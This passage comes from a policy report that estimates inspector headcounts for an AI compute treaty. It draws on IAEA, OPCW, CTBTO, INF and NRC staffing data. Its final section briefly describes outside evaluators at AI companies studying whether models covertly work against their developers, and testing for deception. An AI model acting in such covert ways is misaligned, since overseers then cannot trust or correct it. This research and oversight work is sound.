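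The 848 staff also exclude the lawyers, recruiters and accountants who serve the whole IAEA. A stand-alone AI inspectorate would have to employ its own. The agency's 2026 budget gives €94.6 million to policy, management and administration. About a quarter of that pays for building security and upkeep, which leaves €71 million. Nuclear verification accounts for half of the rest of the agency's operating budget, so its share of this overhead is about €36 million, or 21% of its own €171.4 million. Adding 21% to 848 gives about 1,025 people, or 3.7 per inspector instead of 3.1. This assumes that staff numbers are proportional to spending, so the second digit of 3.7 means little, but the figure is probably closer than 3.1 to what a new organisation would need.

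In June 2025, 199 of the 1,335 regular professional posts across the whole IAEA (15%) were vacant, according to the agency's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). The vacancy rate had been 11% two years earlier. The agency received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy, but it had delayed some recruitment to save money. An AI inspectorate with the same 15% vacancy rate would need about 118 posts to have 100 people at work.

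### What counts as a field day

The figure of 52 field days needs care because the formula for the number of inspectors divides by it. The Bulletin gives a similar result for 2021, when about 280 inspectors "collectively" spent over 14,600 days in the field. But the IAEA publication with the 2015 figures also says that the average inspector is on the road for around 100 days a year. If days on the road were the same as field days, 132 inspectors could have done all the fieldwork in 2015.

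A field day is probably one inspector's day at a site, with the remaining days away probably spent on travel, rest and training. Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, described the 2023 total in an IAEA news item as calendar days that inspectors spent at nuclear facilities and other locations. The word "collectively" also suggests that the agency adds up each person's days. If so, an average verification takes two inspectors a little over two days.

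The wording allows other definitions. If the total includes some travel and rest, inspectors spend fewer than 52 days a year at sites. If the agency counts a calendar day once for a whole team, and the average team has two people, the 2023 total represents 28,604 person-days. That is 104 for each inspector, which is surprisingly close to the 100 days on the road.

The earlier hypothetical example, with 60 sites and 2,400 person-days of visits, needs 46 inspectors if each spends 52 days in the field and 24 if each spends 100. The better divisor is 52 if the 2,400 person-days include only time at sites, and 100 if they also include travel. Dividing site time by 100 would leave the AI inspectorate with about half the inspectors it needs.

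The number of verifications per inspector, 11.4 a year, avoids this problem because it doesn't use field days. It looks low because inspectors travel in teams, usually of two to ten, so each inspector takes part in at least about 23 visits a year. In the Bulletin's account of a typical day, the team may drive for hours, spend half an hour clearing security, meet the operator and review the site's records before spending four to six hours inside the plant. Data-center inspectors wouldn't need protective suits or radiation badges, but they would still have to travel, clear security and meet the operator.

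Some jobs are also much larger than the average. Baker describes a full inventory of a large facility that takes as many person-days as 15 to 31 average verifications. An AI treaty's first count of a large data center might be closer to that inventory than to an average verification.

### The 2026 budget as a guide to skills

The IAEA plans to spend €150.1 million on safeguards implementation from its regular budget in 2026. It lists another €33.5 million of work that it can do only if donors fund it. The table shows how the shares change when that unfunded work is included, and gives each budget line's approximate counterpart in an AI inspectorate.

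| Work | Regular budget | Share | Share including unfunded work | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three operations divisions | €68.6m | 46% | 38% | Visiting teams and country analysts |
| Instruments | €25.0m | 17% | 18% | Data-center and hardware-security engineers |
| Information technology | €18.2m | 12% | 14% | Software and security engineers |
| Information analysis | €14.4m | 10% | 11% | Arms-control and intelligence analysts |
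| Laboratories | €12.6m | 8% | 9% | Chip laboratory, trusted center for re-running workloads |
| Planning, quality and training | €9.5m | 6% | 9% | Method designers, including cryptographers, and trainers |
| Special projects | €1.9m | 1% | 1% | None |

Only €1.4 million of the unfunded work is for the operations divisions, and the rest is technical work, analysis and training. The regular budget therefore covers less support than the agency thinks its inspectors need, and an AI inspectorate that copied the 46% share would start with the same shortage.

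A division's share of the budget can differ from its share of staff because some of the money goes to things other than salaries. The instruments budget also covers buying and repairing equipment, and by mid-2025 the department had about 55,600 items on its register, which had cost more than €259 million. At an assumed €150,000 a year per post, a unit with €10 million would employ 60 people if it spent 90% of the money on salaries, but 33 if it spent half. The operations divisions receive 46% of the money, and the same share of the 848 staff would be about 390 people, well above the 275 regularly deployed inspectors. Travel, which the divisions also pay for, probably explains some of the difference, and managers, assistants and other staff who are rarely deployed may explain the rest.

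With those cautions, the budget supports the broad conclusion that fewer than half of the specialists in a mature inspectorate may be people who visit sites, with the rest divided fairly evenly among several technical fields. No single support unit is close to the operations divisions in size.

The IAEA's budget is little help in estimating how many machine-learning engineers a treaty would need. Nuclear inspectors check an operator's records and measurements, but nobody at the IAEA has to approve each use of a reactor, whereas inspectors under Scher and colleagues' proposal would approve each training run.

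The budget is also a poor guide to the cost of developing new equipment. Supplying and servicing instruments takes €22.2 million of the instruments line, and developing new ones takes €2.8 million, or 11%. That split suits an agency with established equipment, such as the metal seals the IAEA has used since the 1960s. The IAEA planned to expand use of a new seal from 2023 and was still gradually replacing the metal ones in mid-2025. An AI inspectorate would need a much larger development team in its first years because it would have few proven devices to supply.

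### How well the ratios fit data centers

The ratio of five sites per inspector is the least likely to carry over to an AI treaty, because computation can't be measured the way nuclear material can. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, count fuel assemblies and analyse samples, and the Bulletin describes laboratories that detect less than a trillionth of a gram on a cotton cloth. Chips are at least as easy to count, and counting them doesn't require a radiation laboratory. But a forbidden training run leaves no physical residue to sample, so inspectors would have to monitor it as it happens or rely on logs they can check later. An AI inspector could therefore cover fewer sites if the treaty limits what chips do, but perhaps as many or more if it limits only the number of chips.

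The faster a site could break the training limit, the fewer sites each inspector could cover, so the ratio also depends on where the limit is set. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, while the IAEA's shortest category runs up to two years. No reasonable number of extra visits would be enough, so inspectors would need to be at the site continuously or have equipment that they trusted. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same site would need about three years, which falls in the IAEA's medium-term category. Periodic visits would then make more sense, and the nuclear ratio would be a more reasonable starting point.

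The contents of a data center change faster too. A nuclear inspector can seal a cask of spent fuel and come back years later to see whether anyone has opened it. Servers have to keep running, so technicians replace the parts that fail. Each repair could break a seal, which someone must then inspect and replace. This would add person-days at every site, even if no operator cheated.

The IAEA's ratios also come almost entirely from countries without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, which would matter most to a compute treaty, are both nuclear-weapon states. Along with France, Russia and the United Kingdom, they let the IAEA inspect only selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. The 2026 regular budget gives about €1.5 million to inspections in these five states, or 2% of the operations divisions' money, and all of the divisions' unfunded work is in these states too.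 Iran, a difficult case, takes 15% of the same money. Two rivals checking each other's most valuable AI projects would probably want close inspection like Iran's, so each inspector would cover fewer sites.

The IAEA's ratio of five sites per inspector also partly reflects what governments will pay for. Its members held the 2026 budget at the 2025 level in cash terms, even though the agency expected more work. When the department revised its method for planning inspections, it had to keep the new plans within existing resources. An AI inspectorate that wanted more certainty, or faced a more urgent threat, would need fewer sites per inspector.

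The ratio of staff to inspectors, 3.1 or about 3.7 with central administration, is a better guide, although the differences between nuclear safeguards and a compute treaty could raise or lower it. New devices, stricter security and the search for hidden sites would all raise it. That search is already growing in nuclear work, where the IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025. Having fewer member states would lower the ratio by reducing desk work. Of the 190 states with safeguards agreements in 2023, 100 had a protocol for countries with little or no nuclear material, and most of these still needed a yearly evaluation. The Narrow agreement, with two members, would avoid nearly all of that work, while the Broad one would have about as much as the IAEA. In the early years, the need for new equipment would probably add more staff than a smaller membership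 would remove, so 3.7 looks more like a minimum than an average.

Field days per inspector should carry over best to an AI treaty, because they are limited mostly by what people can do, whether they inspect reactors or server racks. The main exception would be engineers who read secret code, if the inspectorate restricted their outside contact, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. An estimate would have to count them separately.

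A new inspectorate would also lack the IAEA's supply of experienced people. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course in ten modules, partly at real nuclear facilities that member states lend. Eleven inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven had started in March. By the IAEA's staffing figures, 249 regular professional staff left the agency as a whole in the two years to June 2025, or about 11% a year. If inspectors leave at the same rate, a group of 275 would lose about 30 a year, more than the 22 that two consecutive classes could replace. Training all 275 in consecutive classes of eleven would take 25 courses, or more than twelve years, even if nobody left. An AI treaty would need larger classes, several running at once, and experienced inspectors borrowed from elsewhere to teach them.

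## Staffing ratios from the OPCW and the CTBTO

The OPCW and the CTBTO work differently from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the same declared sites year after year. The OPCW sends small teams into commercial chemical plants to check that nobody is using them to make weapons. The CTBTO watches for nuclear explosions with a worldwide network of sensors, and trains a reserve of inspectors to send if a state suspects a test. Both arrangements matter for AI because companies own most large data centers and sensors could monitor them between visits.

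### Industry inspections at the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals. OPCW (2025), the budget decision for 2026 and 2027, approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and a budget of €82.9 million. Verification accounts for €33.2 million (40%) of that budget. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the number of OPCW inspectors at about 100. Each inspector therefore accounts for about 2.1 industry inspections a year, compared with 11.4 verifications at the IAEA. An AI treaty with 210 visits a year would need about 18 inspectors at the IAEA's rate and about 100 at the OPCW's.

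The length of the visits doesn't explain the gap. The Convention limits most industry inspections to 96 hours at plants with higher-risk chemicals and 24 hours at the rest. Suppose a quarter of the 210 inspections last four days, the others last one, and each team has four members. The programme would then take 1,470 person-days on site, or about 15 per inspector. Even if every inspection lasted four days, it would take only 34 days per inspector, well below the IAEA's 52 field days per inspector.

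If preparation, travel and report-writing add ten working days per team member for each inspection, the industry programme takes up about 99 days of each inspector's time, roughly half of a 200-day working year. Inspectors spend the other half on work that the count of 210 leaves out.

Some of that work is training. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists about a year of courses, on subjects from handling live nerve agents to diplomatic negotiation. Excluding the initial training of new inspectors, the courses had more than 140 places, some of which went to other staff. Inspectors also check old and abandoned chemical weapons and go on non-routine missions, which over the past decade have been in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

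No member has ever requested a formal challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States have asked for less formal missions instead, and the OPCW has set up an Office of Special Missions to organise them. A situation centre supports teams in the field around the clock. An AI inspectorate would have to pay for similar readiness even in a year without challenge inspections, so, as with the OPCW, the number of routine visits per inspector would make it look less busy than it is.

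### Why 210 inspections and not 241

The OPCW plans 241 industry inspections for 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India argues that this would restore the pre-pandemic level and should not count as an increase. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, India also thought the OPCW could afford 241 inspections in 2026 without a larger budget. The plan for 2027 may have changed since, because CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists a further Executive Council decision on that year's budget in October 2026.

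The budget gives India's argument some support. Between 2026 and 2027, the number of industry inspections rises by 15%, but the verification budget rises by only 3%, or about €963,000. That is €31,000 for each extra inspection, compared with an average of €158,000 per inspection across the whole verification budget. The comparison is rough because the budget also pays for other verification work and salaries change from year to year. Even so, most of the cost seems to come from keeping trained inspectors on staff, and sending them on another trip is comparatively cheap.

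This means that halving the number of visits under an AI treaty would probably reduce staff by much less than half, and that the ratio of 2.1 inspections per inspector partly reflects a budget negotiation. At 241 inspections, the same 100 people would average 2.4 each.

### The people the OPCW recruits

The OPCW's recent job advertisement *Inspector (P-3)* describes four specialisms. Analytical chemists plan the sampling and interpret the results. Chemical production technologists review documents and calculate whether the materials entering a plant match what comes out. Munitions specialists identify weapons and watch their destruction. Health and safety specialists, many of them paramedics, look after the team.

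The production technologist has the closest counterpart in a data center, a machine-learning engineer who would compare the available computing time with the declared work. An AI inspection team would rarely need a paramedic or a munitions expert, so it could be smaller or include more engineers.

Candidates with an advanced degree need at least five years' experience. The advertisement closed in February 2026 for a start in August, so the OPCW allowed almost six months for recruitment before training began. Professional staff can normally serve no more than seven years, so the OPCW has to replace at least 14 inspectors a year to maintain a staff of 100. Only 11 new inspectors completed their initial training in the year its readiness report covers.

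The OPCW acknowledges that its seven-year limit on service makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills, and its members agreed in November 2024 to let it rehire former inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit causes a brain drain and advise an AI body to learn from it. A similar limit at an AI body might reassure states that worry about inspectors accumulating secrets or forming loyalties, but the body would have to replace at least 14% of its inspectors each year, in jobs that are already hard to fill.

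The OPCW's 2026 budget gives a rough estimate of its total staff. If each post costs €150,000, as assumed earlier for the IAEA, and 75% to 85% of the budget goes to staff, it would support about 415 to 470 people. That is four to five people per inspector, compared with about 3.7 at the IAEA, including its share of central administration.

### The CTBTO's sensors and analysts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The CTBTO already runs most of the treaty's monitoring system, and by the end of 2025 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities (CTBTO, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Most of the planned facilities are stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea or air, or radioactive particles and gases, and 16 are laboratories.

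The budget for 2026 is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025. At the end of 2025 the organisation had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts, divided as follows.

| Work | Staff | Share | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 78 | 24% | Engineers who install and maintain monitoring equipment |
| Analysis center | 103 | 32% | Analysts and software engineers who process the readings |
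| On-site inspection | 33 | 10% | Planners and trainers for challenge inspections |
| Quality management | 4 | 1% | Auditors of the inspectorate's own methods |
| Management, administration, law and external relations | 107 | 33% | The same |

These 325 people amount to 0.96 per planned facility, or 1.06 per certified one. The figure leaves out most of the people who keep the stations running, because local operators in the 89 host countries do the daily work. If each certified facility had one full-time local employee, the total would be about two people per facility. In 2025, the CTBTO helped repair or maintain more than 130 stations, some remotely, and worked on 62 projects to renew old equipment.

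The analysis center in Vienna, officially the International Data Centre, receives the stations' readings in near real time. Software combines signals from several stations into a list of possible events, with an estimated time and place for each. Analysts check and correct the list before the center publishes it. In 2025 a working group of member states approved a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. Other staff examine measurements of radioactive material and model the winds that might have carried it. The center sends its results to member states, which decide for themselves whether an event looks like a nuclear test. Its 103 staff therefore do only part of the analysis, and some write software or run the computers.

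A sensor network doesn't seem to need fewer staff per facility than a programme of visits. Leaving out central administration, the CTBTO has 0.71 verification staff per certified facility, and the IAEA's safeguards department has 0.62 staff per site. The comparison is loose, since many of the IAEA's sites are small and many of the CTBTO's stations are remote. But the CTBTO's staff provide readings at every hour of the year, which the IAEA's visits can't.

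The CTBTO's administration is also large for an organisation of its size. Its 107 managers, lawyers and other central staff add 49% to the 218 people who work on verification, while the IAEA's central administration adds only about 21% to safeguards. Part of the difference comes from the CTBTO's efforts to persuade more countries to ratify the treaty, but without the legal and external relations division the figure would still be 32%. Small organisations also need personnel and accounts departments, and have fewer inspectors to spread them over. Adding 49% to the IAEA's 3.1 staff per inspector gives 4.6, which falls within the range estimated for the OPCW. For a stand-alone AI inspectorate of a few hundred people, a ratio between 3.7 and 4.6 therefore seems more realistic than 3.1.

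An inspectorate for an AI compute treaty could have a lower vacancy rate than the IAEA, where 15% of regular professional posts were empty. The CTBTO cut its rate to about 5% in 2025, so it needed about 105 posts for every 100 people at work.

### Inspectors in reserve

The CTBTO has no standing force of inspectors. The 33 people in its inspection division plan operations, develop equipment and train outsiders as inspectors. By the end of 2025, they had a roster of 140 people and another 96 in training. Once the treaty is in force, a member state could request an inspection, and the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it.

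The CTBT's protocol limits an inspection team to 40 inspectors in the country at any one time, except during drilling. The team could stay for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more. A full team would use 2,400 person-days in 60 days and 5,200 in 130. The longer inspection would equal more than a third of the IAEA's field days for 2023, if the IAEA's figure is in person-days.

No real inspection has taken place, so the best evidence of what one requires comes from exercises. The third large exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, was due to run in the Erongo region of Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports about 250 international experts and about 150 tonnes of equipment. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports a search area of about 900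 square kilometres and a cost of N$150 million. At an assumed 17 Namibian dollars to the US dollar, the cost is about US$9 million, or 6% of the CTBTO's annual budget.

Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an exercise with a fictional scenario, invented data and no nuclear material, set in an area where some soil is naturally rich in uranium. Inspectors looking for radioactivity there have to rule out an innocent source, much as inspectors under an AI compute treaty would have to rule out a legal workload before treating a high power reading as evidence of cheating.

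If all 250 people stayed for the full 42 days, the exercise took 10,500 person-days, of which a team of 40 accounts for 1,680. The remaining 8,820 overstate the support a real inspection would need, because some participants were evaluators and an exercise also needs people to run the scenario. But a real team would still depend on drivers, medical staff, communications specialists and a headquarters group in Vienna.

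An inspection can also draw many staff from the rest of an organisation. In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik expected CTBTO staff to make up 32% of about 250 participants. That is about 80 people, a quarter of the organisation and more than twice the size of its inspection division. While they were away, somebody else had to do their work or it had to wait. An AI inspectorate that plans to staff challenge inspections from its other divisions would face the same interruption, but could not schedule six weeks for it a year ahead, as the CTBTO did.

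The CTBTO does not appear to have published an evaluation of the Namibia exercise, so we cannot yet say how well the teams did. But the preparations show how slowly inspection equipment can develop. Of the 17 techniques that Summers and Bramnik list, inspectors fully practised only four in 2008. The CTBTO expected to have 14 fully available for Namibia, 18 years later. It still had only a concept for drilling, which could provide the most direct evidence of an underground test. The CTBTO has been working without a treaty in force, and a government facing an urgent AI threat might spend much faster, but an AI inspectorate could still lack some of its devices after a few years.

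A challenge inspection of a data center should be much smaller, because the team would search a building or a campus instead of 900 square kilometres and wouldn't need 150 tonnes of equipment. But Scher and colleagues' draft gives the team only 24 hours from the request to arrive, whereas the test-ban treaty allows six days. The CTBTO's roster members and trainees come from 74 countries, and few people scattered so widely could leave their jobs, collect their equipment and reach a site in a day. An AI inspectorate would need at least the first team on its permanent staff.

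Paperwork could delay that team as well. In May 2025, 28 years after the Convention took effect, 20 of the OPCW's members had still not given complete information about visas for inspectors, and 51 had not named the airports or other entry points a team could use. An AI inspectorate would need some of its lawyers to get visas, flight permits and radio frequencies agreed before anyone requested an inspection.

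### What an AI inspectorate could borrow

The OPCW's most useful precedent is its routine access to private companies' plants, which its inspectors enter under a written confidentiality procedure. An AI inspectorate could adopt similar rules for chip counts, building plans and power readings. It would need a few more security staff at headquarters to classify the documents, control who sees them and investigate leaks.

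The precedent is weaker for model code, because someone who copies a model's parameters has the finished product, while a chemist who has seen a production line would still have to build a plant. Rules modeled on the OPCW's would need to be much stricter for the engineers who approve training runs, perhaps including the period of isolation that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

An AI inspectorate could borrow the CTBTO's idea of sending continuous readings from every site to one group of analysts, but the CTBTO's staffing ratio is hard to transfer. A nuclear explosion sends signals around the world, so several stations can detect the same test and the network doesn't have to grow with the number of places where a test might happen. A training run can be detected reliably only at its own site, so each new monitored site would need its own sensors.

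An AI inspectorate would probably also collect more data than the CTBTO. The CTBTO's network carries an average of 36 gigabytes a day, while a single video camera recording at an assumed 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes. The inspectorate would probably have to process most readings inside the data center and send only summaries, so its engineers would need to maintain and protect computers as well as sensors at every site.

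Gaps in the readings would also matter more under a compute treaty. The CTBTO's communications links were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, and power cuts and maintenance at some stations caused most of the downtime. The same downtime would total about 298 hours a year, long enough for a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP ten times. Equipment that stored its readings until the link came back would solve much of the problem, but a power cut to the equipment itself would still need an explanation, and perhaps a visit.

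### The case for combining the two

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would resemble the OPCW as an institution, especially in its dealings with industry, but would rely mainly on continuous monitoring, as the CTBTO does. A global network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when the data looked suspicious or a state requested a visit.

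They also want some challenge inspections to start automatically when monitoring detects unusual computing activity because, they argue, states rarely make a formal accusation against a country with a powerful ally. The OPCW's record fits this, although its less formal missions show that states can sometimes get inspectors in another way.

The historical data support the proposal only in part. In the 33 treaties studied, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties did. The data show what negotiators have agreed to, but not whether the monitoring caught more violations or needed fewer people.

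The researchers acknowledge three weaknesses in the comparison with AI. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge how dangerous a capability is, which is harder than testing for a banned substance. AI companies can pay senior engineers several times an inspector's salary. And AI changes in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the inspectorate would have to keep revising its procedures. The researchers leave aside whether the United States and China would agree to such a treaty.

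The network also has gaps. A government would not volunteer readings from a site where it was cheating, and a data center with its own power station might hardly appear in the grid data.

Automatic challenge inspections could also need many inspectors. If the system checked 500 sites once a day and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, it would raise about 183 false alarms a year. Sending four inspectors to a site for five days after each one would take 3,650 person-days a year. That would require 70 inspectors, at the IAEA's rate of 52 field days each. At one false alarm in 10,000 checks, seven inspectors would be enough. Analysts could review each alarm before anyone travels, as the CTBTO's analysts review its software's list of events. This would cut the number of trips, but the inspections would no longer be fully automatic, and a state could put pressure on the analysts.

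## How many people continuous presence takes

Inspectors who lived next to a data center could answer an alarm in minutes, without waiting for a flight or a visa. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips at first, which could mean that an inspector is always in the building or only that one may enter at any time. Once negotiators have settled which sites a treaty covers, the choice between these two arrangements probably affects the number of inspectors more than any other. It can multiply that number by more than 20.

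### Filling one post all year

Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 5.3 full-time employees. A year has 8,760 hours, and each employee works about 1,650 of them. That assumes 206 eight-hour shifts, which is 260 weekdays minus 54 days for leave, holidays, sickness and training. A two-person post takes 10.6 employees. Two is a sensible minimum, because one person can't follow a repair technician around the building and watch the camera screens at the same time.

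The 1,650 hours allow for ordinary leave, but not for long absences, unfilled jobs, supervisors or time away from the site. The table uses assumed figures to add these to a two-person post.

| Step | Assumption | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people present at every hour | 17,520 hours ÷ 1,650 | 10.6 |
| Cover for long absences and vacancies | Add 10% | 11.7 |
| Supervision | Add a site chief and a deputy | 13.7 |
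| Rotation | A quarter of working time goes on travel, debriefing and work elsewhere | 18.2 |

Keeping two inspectors on duty at all times therefore takes a staff of about 18, or nine per post. Distrust could raise that number. If one of the two must always be American and the other Chinese, a Chinese inspector can't fill in for a sick American, so each country needs its own reserve.

In the earlier example, visiting 60 sites twice a year takes 46 inspectors if each spends 52 days a year in the field, as IAEA inspectors do. Keeping a two-person post at each site would take about 1,100 inspectors, or 24 times as many. Doubling the number of visits instead would take only 92. Each resident inspector can work about 155 shifts a year on site, three times the IAEA figure. But a two-person post takes 2,190 shifts a year, compared with 40 person-days for two visits to a site.

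At the €150,000 per post assumed earlier, 18 inspectors would cost about €2.7 million a year, before headquarters support. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at $500,000, which implies about $310 million for a site with 10,000, so the resident team's annual cost would be roughly 1% of the price of the chips. At a 16-chip cluster, the same team would cost more than five times as much as the chips each year. For large sites, recruiting enough qualified inspectors would probably be harder than funding them.

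### Thirty people at a missile plant

The best-documented precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, 24 hours a day, for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the American team at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, which had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The plant still assembled the SS-25, which was legal and had a similar first stage, so the Americans had to make sure no SS-20s left in SS-25 canisters.

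The inspectors watched the plant's gates, patrolled its perimeter and measured railcars large enough to hold a missile, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside. Thirty people present all year make 10,950 person-days, or 77% of the field days that the IAEA reported for 1,367 nuclear sites in 2023.

No more than 30 people could be there at once, so the total staff must have been larger. Two American colonels alternated as site commander, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If everyone else had also alternated, filling 30 places would have required 60 people. The early team included military officers, who ran the site and dealt with the Soviet side, and 23 contractor staff, including civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs. If six of the 30 did work other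 than monitoring and the other 24 each worked 48 hours a week, they could have kept about seven posts filled around the clock. With a total staff of 60, that is nearly nine people per post. This is close to the result in the table above, though both depend on assumptions.

The Soviet team in Magna, Utah, started with 21 people and worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals. If that means one day in three, three residents could fill a post around the clock by each working an average of 56 hours a week. Shifts that long might suit a gate where vehicles arrive occasionally, but they would be a poor way to staff a job that requires someone to study readings overnight.

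Resident teams also need housing and equipment. At Votkinsk, Soviet engineers built three dormitories and an office building, and ten American cargo flights brought furniture and equipment. After a year the railcar scanner still wasn't working, so the United States did not yet consider the system fully operational. Inspectors at a data center near a city could rent apartments, but they too might lack some of their equipment for the first year or more.

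The host also needs people. American staff had to escort the Soviet inspectors to every event they attended in Utah. To keep an escort with foreign inspectors at all hours, a government would need at least 5.3 people for each escort post, and the inspectorate's headcount would not include them.

Even a permanent team can't guarantee compliance, because inspectors at a gate can report what leaves but can't stop it. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) recounts that in March 1990, during a disagreement between the two sides, a railcar carrying an intercontinental missile left the plant.

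Most of the INF Treaty's inspectors visited sites rather than living beside them. Each government kept inspectors constantly at one of the other's plants and relied on visits everywhere else. In the first 60 days, visiting American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance* reported in 1988 that the American inspection agency had about 300 government employees and would spend $82.9 million that year.

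A gate team like the one at Votkinsk could confirm that no chips had entered or left a data center unrecorded, but not what the chips were computing, and a finished model can leave through a network cable. The method suits chip plants better because the chips have to leave by road. With a team of 30 at each plant, monitoring 20 cutting-edge plants, Scher and Thiergart's upper estimate, would take 600 people on site at any time, although a plant with few shipments could manage with far fewer.

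### Iran and American nuclear plants

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave the IAEA unusually close access without a permanent post at every site. Defense One's *The Tiny, Cash-Strapped Agency at the Heart of the Iran Deal* reported that Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, expected to maintain a pool of about 150 inspectors who would travel to Iran and monitor activities there from a distance. In a 2017 speech, Amano said inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran. If that total counts each inspector's days separately, about eight inspectors were in the country on an average day, far fewer than the 30 allowed at Votkinsk.

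At 52 field days each, 58 inspectors could cover the 3,000 days, so most of the 150 probably divided their time between Iran and other duties. The IAEA's 2026 budget implies a similar number. Its two lines for Iran, of about €10.5 million and €2.3 million, would support 51 inspectors at the roughly €250,000 that the agency's three operations divisions spend for each regularly deployed inspector.

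Eight people could cover a country partly because cameras and seals worked when the inspectors were elsewhere. Another reason is that enriching uranium for a weapon takes much longer than breaking a compute limit could. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

Because access to Iran broke down, returning inspectors would not know how much nuclear material or how many uranium-enriching centrifuges it has, according to Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026). In June 2026 the agency was also waiting for €250 million in overdue contributions, and its head warned that it might be unable to pay salaries after mid-August. When money runs short, an inspection body can postpone some visits, but if it relies on constant presence, any unfilled shift leaves a gap in its evidence.

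American nuclear power plants have a form of resident inspection that needs fewer people. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at commercial plants, normally at least two per site. They live nearby, may enter the plant at any time and work mostly ordinary hours, with some nights and weekends. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine particular systems.

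Two inspectors work about 3,300 hours a year between them, so even if their shifts never overlapped, an inspector would be present only 38% of the time. At roughly 55 sites, two per site comes to 110 people. Keeping two on duty at every hour would take about 580, before any allowance for supervision or rotation. Daytime presence works well enough at these sites because the inspectors are mainly looking for poor maintenance and unsafe habits, which persist overnight, and because the operator needs a licence from the same agency. But a rival state running a secret project could schedule the work for hours when no inspector was present.

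### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them for weeks or months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions to the team's reports but cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

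OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Known size or length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |
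| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Not announced |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

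Six full-time people work about 9,900 hours a year, barely enough to keep one post filled around the clock. But evaluators don't need to work in shifts, because the records they read will still be there the next day. The number of evaluation teams depends on the number of developers rather than data centers, because a team with access to a developer's internal systems can study models trained in several data centers.

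Apollo's team supplies 24 person-months, or two full-time equivalents, to examine four questions, which is six person-months per question. If a treaty body asked ten questions of similar difficulty each year at each of five developers, it would need 300 person-months, or 25 machine-learning specialists. Keeping two people at each of just two data centers at all times would take more than 25 people, although most of them could have skills that are easier to find.

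However, nobody has shown that six is enough. The companies and evaluators agreed to the arrangements voluntarily and have not published a calculation of how many people the work requires. A month before Anthropic's announcement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff for the job, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

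Restrictions on access may matter more than team size. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee it hasn't pre-approved, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material.

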